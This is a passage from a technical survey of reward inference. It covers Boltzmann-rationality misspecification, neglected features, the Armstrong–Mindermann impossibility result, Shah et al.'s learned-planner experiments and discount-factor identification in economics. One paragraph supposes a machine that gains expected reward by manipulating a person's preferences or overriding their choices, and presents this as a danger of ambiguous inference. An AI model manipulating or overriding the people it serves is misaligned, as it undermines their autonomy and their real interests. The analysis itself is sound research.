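Combining the four types of feedback almost entirely made up for bad comparisons, ratings or stops, but not for bad demonstrations. Baur and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations limit performance and that errors in the other types reduce it only slightly further. The two grids in the table fit this conclusion, but in a third grid, bad demonstrations lowered the score from 95 to 73, and errors in all four types lowered it to 54.

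These losses are consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem that a wrong β is harmless for ranking policies, because the theorem assumes unlimited data. The observer in these grids had one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. At β = 0.1, a demonstrator with two options chooses one that is worth 0.5 less than the other almost half the time. An observer who assumes β = 10 expects this less than 1 percent of the time, so they treat each such mistake as strong evidence about the reward.

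The test also makes the data less informative at the same time as it makes the observer's assumption wrong. Separating the two effects would require an observer who sees the same noisy data and knows how noisy they are.

The theorem also covers only one source of data. With several sources, overestimating β for one does more than rescale the reward, because the observer gives that source too much weight relative to the others. All the feedback in these tests was synthetic, and the errors were random. A bias that affected a person's demonstrations, comparisons and ratings in the same way might not cancel out.

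### Features that people overlook

A person can be careful about one aspect of a task and careless about another. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider somebody who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee. The teacher keeps the cup away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it gets to people. Merker and colleagues model this by giving each feature of the task its own β. For comparisons between two trajectories, the probability of preferring a trajectory ξ is proportional to

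exp( Σ_l β_l w_l φ_l(ξ) )

where φ_l measures feature l, w_l is how much the person cares about it, and β_l is how much attention they pay to it.

The teacher's behavior depends only on the product of attention β_l and caring w_l, so an observer who assumes that the teacher attends equally to everything infers weights proportional to β_l w_l. If all the β_l are equal, this only rescales the reward. But if the teacher cares equally about the laptop and the people and gives the people half as much attention, the observer infers that the people matter half as much as the laptop. By Skalse and Abate's central lemma, the Boltzmann model is not robust to this kind of error, because the teacher acts like someone who ranks policies differently.

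Merker and colleagues use the variance in the demonstrations to detect which features the teacher neglected. The robot discards what it inferred about those features, tells the teacher to focus on them, and asks the teacher to compare pairs of trajectories that differ in them. In simulation, discarding the unreliable inferences improved on standard methods by up to 30.8 percent when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, discarding these inferences and telling the teacher where to focus each significantly improved the inferred reward, and they worked better together.

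Because only the product β_l w_l affects behavior, a teacher who overlooks a feature can act exactly like one who doesn't care about it. The method needs other information to separate the two cases, so it uses a language model to identify which features are irrelevant to the task.

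## Learning the reward and the behavior model together

Other biases besides inattention can look like preferences. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long tasks take concludes that the student wanted to finish earlier, but one who assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so one option is to have an algorithm learn the behavior model from the same data as the reward.

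### Many planners for one policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the reward and the behavior model can't be learned together without further assumptions. They call a behavior model a planner and ask which pairs of planner and reward produce the observed policy. They assume an observer who knows the whole policy and the environment perfectly.

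Suppose the agent in the take-or-wait example has γ = 0.9 and always waits, then collects at M. The table shows three pairs that produce this policy.

| Planner | Reward for taking | Reward for waiting | Reward for collecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes its return | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| Minimizes its return | −10 | 0 | −12 |
| Waits and collects whatever the reward is | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The minimizer waits because −10.8 for waiting is lower than −10 for taking. A machine that maximized the same reward function would take the 10, or walk away with nothing if it could. The zeros in the last row could be any other numbers, because that planner ignores the reward and always returns the same policy. This proves Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, which states that for any policy and any reward, some planner maps the reward to the policy.

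Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help distinguish an agent that maximizes R from one that minimizes −R, because the two behave the same way at every discount factor and under all transition probabilities.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show how much return a machine could lose because of this ambiguity. Whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some possible reward is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. This is because a policy's regret under R and its regret under −R always add up to the full range of returns from the worst policy to the best, so one of the two must be at least half of that range. In the example, a machine that waits has a regret of 0 under the first row and 0.8 under the second. A machine that flips a coin has a regret of 0.4 under both.

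### Why simplicity does not settle it

The usual response to such a result is a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to explanations with shorter descriptions. One might expect this prior to count against the planner in the last row, because that planner contains the entire policy. A list of what a person would do in every situation seems much longer than "maximize return" plus a list of the person's tastes.

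But the policy doesn't have to be written as a list. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. One way to describe a policy is to describe the true planner and reward and add an instruction to run the planner on the reward. The planner that ignores its input can therefore contain the true planner and reward as a subroutine.

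Suppose the true pair of planner and reward takes 1,000 bits to describe, and the instruction to compute the policy from that pair takes 10. Another 10 bits turn the policy into a planner that ignores its input and attach a reward of zero. This degenerate pair takes at most 1,020 bits, and fewer if the policy has a shorter description that doesn't involve the true pair.

Another degenerate pair combines a greedy planner, which looks only at the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else. Negating both the planner and the reward gives a third. Negating both parts of the true pair also leaves the behavior unchanged, so a person's true reward and its opposite belong to pairs of nearly the same complexity.

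The proof assumes a "reasonable" description language, meaning one that can express these conversions in few bits. Somebody could design a language that describes the true pair as "0" and gives all other pairs extremely long descriptions. Description lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

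A standard simplicity prior halves the weight of an explanation for every extra bit, so even 20 extra bits reduce a pair's starting weight by a factor of about a million. The theorem shows only that the degenerate pairs are not much longer than the shortest pair that fits. For an observer to end up believing them, they must also be shorter than the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture informally that they are.

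They support the conjecture by arguing that an acceptable account of human irrationality contains a lot of detail that the policy doesn't provide. For example, irrelevant numbers have a larger effect on what people will pay for chocolate than on what they will pay for wine, and the account has to include how much of each effect is a mistake. Judgments about what counts as a mistake differ between cultures and between individuals, and people change their answers when someone argues with them.

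This is plausible for people but less so for an actual optimizer. The shortest description of a perfect chess player may well be the rules of chess, the usual rewards for winning and losing, and an instruction to maximize. The true pair could then be the shortest one, although its negative, which minimizes the negated reward, would be only slightly longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also respond to objections. One is that a better measure of simplicity would count computing time, since the greedy planner runs the policy once for every available action. They reply that the planner with the built-in policy takes no longer than the policy, and that a small change to the program makes the greedy planner nearly as fast. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. They answer that one could use one degenerate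 pair in some states and another in the rest, dividing the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion. They regard most such suggestions as attempts to get around the theorem rather than principled views about planners and rewards.

### Assumptions that behavior cannot supply

People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and call these "normative assumptions". Such an assumption might be about which rewards are likely or what roughly rational behavior looks like.

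Looking at how a person reaches a decision might help identify their reward. In their example, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have judged from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites, and the call fits both. An observer who could see whether Alice based her estimate on the cards or on Bob's manner could tell the two rewards apart. But the observer would also have to assume which parts of her thinking represent the cards and which represent Bob.

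The ambiguity is more dangerous if the machine can influence the person it observes. Suppose somebody values tea at 10 and water at 0, but a machine could manipulate them into acting as if water were worth 1,000. Their behavior afterward could mean that water really is worth 1,000 to them in that situation, or that their reward never changed and the machine has overridden their choices. If the machine assigns the first explanation a probability of 2 percent, the expected reward is 20 from the manipulation and 10 from serving tea. Armstrong and Mindermann add that even a machine that is certain of the right reward may gain by overriding a person who pursues it imperfectly.

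### Learning a planner from examples

Shah and colleagues tested two assumptions that rule out the worst explanations. The first is that the observer already knows the reward in some tasks, and the second is that the person is close to optimal. Both of their methods also assume that the person plans the same way in similar tasks. Assuming consistent planning would not be enough on its own, because an agent that minimizes −R also plans the same way everywhere.

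They simulated 12 demonstrators in random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven rewarding or penalizing squares. Six were an optimal agent, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two agents that under- or overestimated how often moves go wrong. The other six were the same agents with Boltzmann noise. The observer modeled the demonstrator's planning with a neural network that takes a grid and its rewards and returns a policy.

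The first method trained this network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. The second trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies with unknown rewards. The table shows the true reward obtained by perfectly optimizing the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over 10 runs.

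| Method | All 12 demonstrators | Optimal | Boltzmann | Naive with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 | 52.8 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann noise | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 | 77.3 |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 | 98.5 |
| Both learned, starting near optimality | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 | 75.8 |
| Both learned, with no such start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
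| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 | 47.7 |

On average, both learned planners did better than either fixed assumption. The fifth row is what we would expect from the impossibility theorem. Joint training without the near-optimal start gave a nearly worthless reward, yet it predicted each of the 12 demonstrators better than any other method when Shah and colleagues moved the walls. An observer who chose a method by its predictions would therefore pick the one with the worst reward. For the optimal demonstrator, this method predicted 72 percent of moves correctly, compared with 64 percent for the version that started near optimality.

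The main practical problem was that a neural network plans only approximately. With an optimal demonstrator, replacing the network with an exact planner raised the score from under 89 percent to 98 percent. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their results support that conclusion for demonstrators without noise. The exact planner wrongly assumed that five of these six demonstrators were optimal, but it still beat both learned planners on all six. However, it failed badly for most of the noisy demonstrators, and the experiment did not include an exact planner that assumed Boltzmann noise.

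The scores also make the assumption of optimality look better than it is. Shah and colleagues suspect that an observer can do well in these grids just by identifying the best square, which a biased agent often reaches eventually. Such a test doesn't show whether the inferred reward ranks other policies correctly.

Applying the first method to people would require knowing what they want in many similar tasks, from evidence other than their behavior. Their biases would also have to be the same in those tasks as in the tasks where their wants are unknown. Shah and colleagues call this a very strong assumption, because people may have different rules of thumb for different kinds of task. The second method needs no known rewards, but people must be good enough at the tasks for training to start near the right answer.

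### Variables that change only the future

Economists often face a smaller version of the problem, in which only one number in the behavior model, the discount factor, is unknown. If the reward can be any function of state and action, every discount factor fits the observed choices equally well. Abbring and Daljord (2018) say in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that researchers usually fix the discount factor at a plausible value such as 0.95. The alternative is an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some variable changes a person's future prospects but not their immediate payoff.

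In a variant of the take-or-wait example with smaller rewards, taking gives 1 and waiting gives 0. At M, the agent can collect a prize or leave with nothing, and it stops in either case. A light at S shows whether the prize will be 1 (blue) or 2 (red). The observer knows that the agent follows the MCE model with α = 1 and that leaving gives 0, but doesn't know γ or the other rewards.

At M, the agent leaves 26.9 percent of the time when the light was blue and 11.9 percent when it was red. These frequencies show that the prizes are 1 and 2. They also give the soft value of M, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of leaving, or 1.313 for blue and 2.127 for red. At S, the agent waits 54.5 percent of the time when the light is blue and 71.4 percent when it is red, so the gap in soft value between waiting and taking is 0.182 for blue and 0.914 for red.

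The exclusion restriction is that the color of the light doesn't affect the immediate reward for waiting or taking. The difference between the gaps must then come entirely from the future:

0.914 − 0.182 = γ × (2.127 − 1.313)

This gives γ = 0.9. Without the restriction, γ could be 0 and the agent could enjoy waiting 0.732 more under a red light. If the restriction is false, the observer infers the wrong γ. For example, if the agent enjoys waiting 0.2 less under a red light, the observer would infer a γ of about 0.65. The observer can sometimes detect the mistake from the data. If the agent enjoyed waiting 0.2 more under a red light, the inferred γ would be about 1.15, which the model doesn't allow.

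In a less tidy, real example from Abbring and Daljord, US patients with insurance paid 25 percent of their drug costs until the year's total reached $2,510, and then the full cost for a while. A patient who ignores the future cuts back only after passing that threshold, while one who looks ahead starts cutting back as the total nears it late in the year. The restriction is that a prescription is worth the same to the patient at two different totals below the threshold.

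The small example has only one solution because the task ends at M. In a longer task, the value of the future depends on γ too, so the equation may have several solutions. In 2002, Magnac and Thesmar avoided this by holding a different quantity fixed. They used the difference in value between choosing an action now and choosing a reference action now, assuming that in both cases the agent takes the reference action next and chooses optimally after that. If a variable leaves this difference unchanged but shifts the rest of the agent's prospects, there is at most one solution for γ. But the difference includes future rewards, and Abbring and Daljord argue that it is hard to think of a real variable that would leave it unchanged. They note that applied researchers often cite Magnac and Thesmar's theorem as if it were about immediate payoffs.

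Abbring and Daljord's restriction is on immediate payoffs, which makes it easier to defend but weaker. They prove that it narrows γ to a finite set, possibly with more than one value, if values very close to 1 are excluded. In an example with three states and two actions, Magnac and Thesmar's restriction gives a γ of 0.31, while Abbring and Daljord's allows both 0.34 and 0.95. The same choices could therefore come from somebody who cares little about the future or somebody who cares about it almost as much as the present.

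### The dispute over present bias

Economists often replace hyperbolic discounting with a simpler version called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. It gives rewards now, one step away and two steps away weights of 1, bγ and bγ², and so on, where b below 1 represents a bias toward the present. (Economists usually write β and δ for b and γ.) A partly naive person also has a mistaken belief about their own future b, which is a third unknown.

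Fang and Wang (2008), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied a model of this kind to women's decisions about mammograms and reported preliminary evidence of both present bias and naivety. In the version published in 2015, they claimed that exclusion restrictions "generically" identify the model. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, rejected this claim. They showed that a model can be generically identified under Fang and Wang's definition even if none of its possible parameter values can be recovered. They also found Fang and Wang's proof incorrect and incomplete.

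Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) think that Fang and Wang's model may be identified despite the flawed proof. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, they analyze sophisticated agents, who correctly foresee their own bias, and prove that, apart from exceptional cases, two exclusion restrictions leave only finitely many pairs of b and γ. Their argument relies on sophistication, however, and does not readily extend to partly naive agents.

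The prize in the example with the light is one step away, so the observer would learn only the product bγ. The observer needs at least three periods to separate b from γ. Suppose the observer measures a weight of 0.40 for a reward one step away and 0.20 for a reward two steps away. Dividing the second weight by the first gives γ = 0.5, and dividing the first by γ gives b = 0.8. But if each weight could be off by up to 0.02, b could be anywhere from 0.66 (a strong bias) to 0.98 (almost none).

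Abbring and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with a million agents, b = 0.8 and γ = 0.5. Exact choice probabilities gave the right values. But in 100 simulated data sets, the estimates spread along the curve where bγ = 0.4, so the product was estimated fairly precisely but b and γ separately were not. They recommend looking for more direct evidence of changing preferences, such as people choosing to restrict their own future options.

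Other assumptions can replace these restrictions. Wang, Weiergraeber and Xiao (2023), in *Identification of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, identify the discount factors of both naive and sophisticated agents in tasks with a deadline. They assume that payoffs stay constant over time and that one action ends the task. The constant payoffs provide an exclusion restriction, because the approaching deadline changes the agent's prospects but not the reward for each action.

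### Beliefs and preferences

A person's beliefs about the environment are also part of the planner. The 2026 survey by Rawat and Rust treats inferring preferences and beliefs as a problem shared by economics and machine learning. They explain that both fields assume people maximize expected reward given what they believe about the effects of their actions. This assumption excludes a planner that minimizes reward, but it does not determine what people believe.

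Suppose somebody's choices show that a gamble is worth 2 to them, and that losing the gamble gives 0. They might think they have a 50 percent chance of winning something worth 4, or a 20 percent chance of winning something worth 10. Only the product of probability and reward affects the choice. Abbring and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by assuming rational expectations, as is standard in economics. The person's beliefs then equal the frequencies in the data, so the observer can calculate them before inferring preferences. If the true chance is 50 percent but the person believes it is 20 percent, this observer infers a reward of 4 when it is really 10.

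Evans and colleagues' algorithm, which inferred tastes and beliefs together from walks to a cafe, relied instead on prior probabilities for both. A known reward can also separate tastes from beliefs. If the same person values a bet on the same event at 0.6, and winning that bet is known to be worth 3 to them, they must believe that the chance is 20 percent. The prize in the original gamble is then worth 10 to them. This method requires the observer to know one reward in advance and to assume that the person holds the same belief in both choices.
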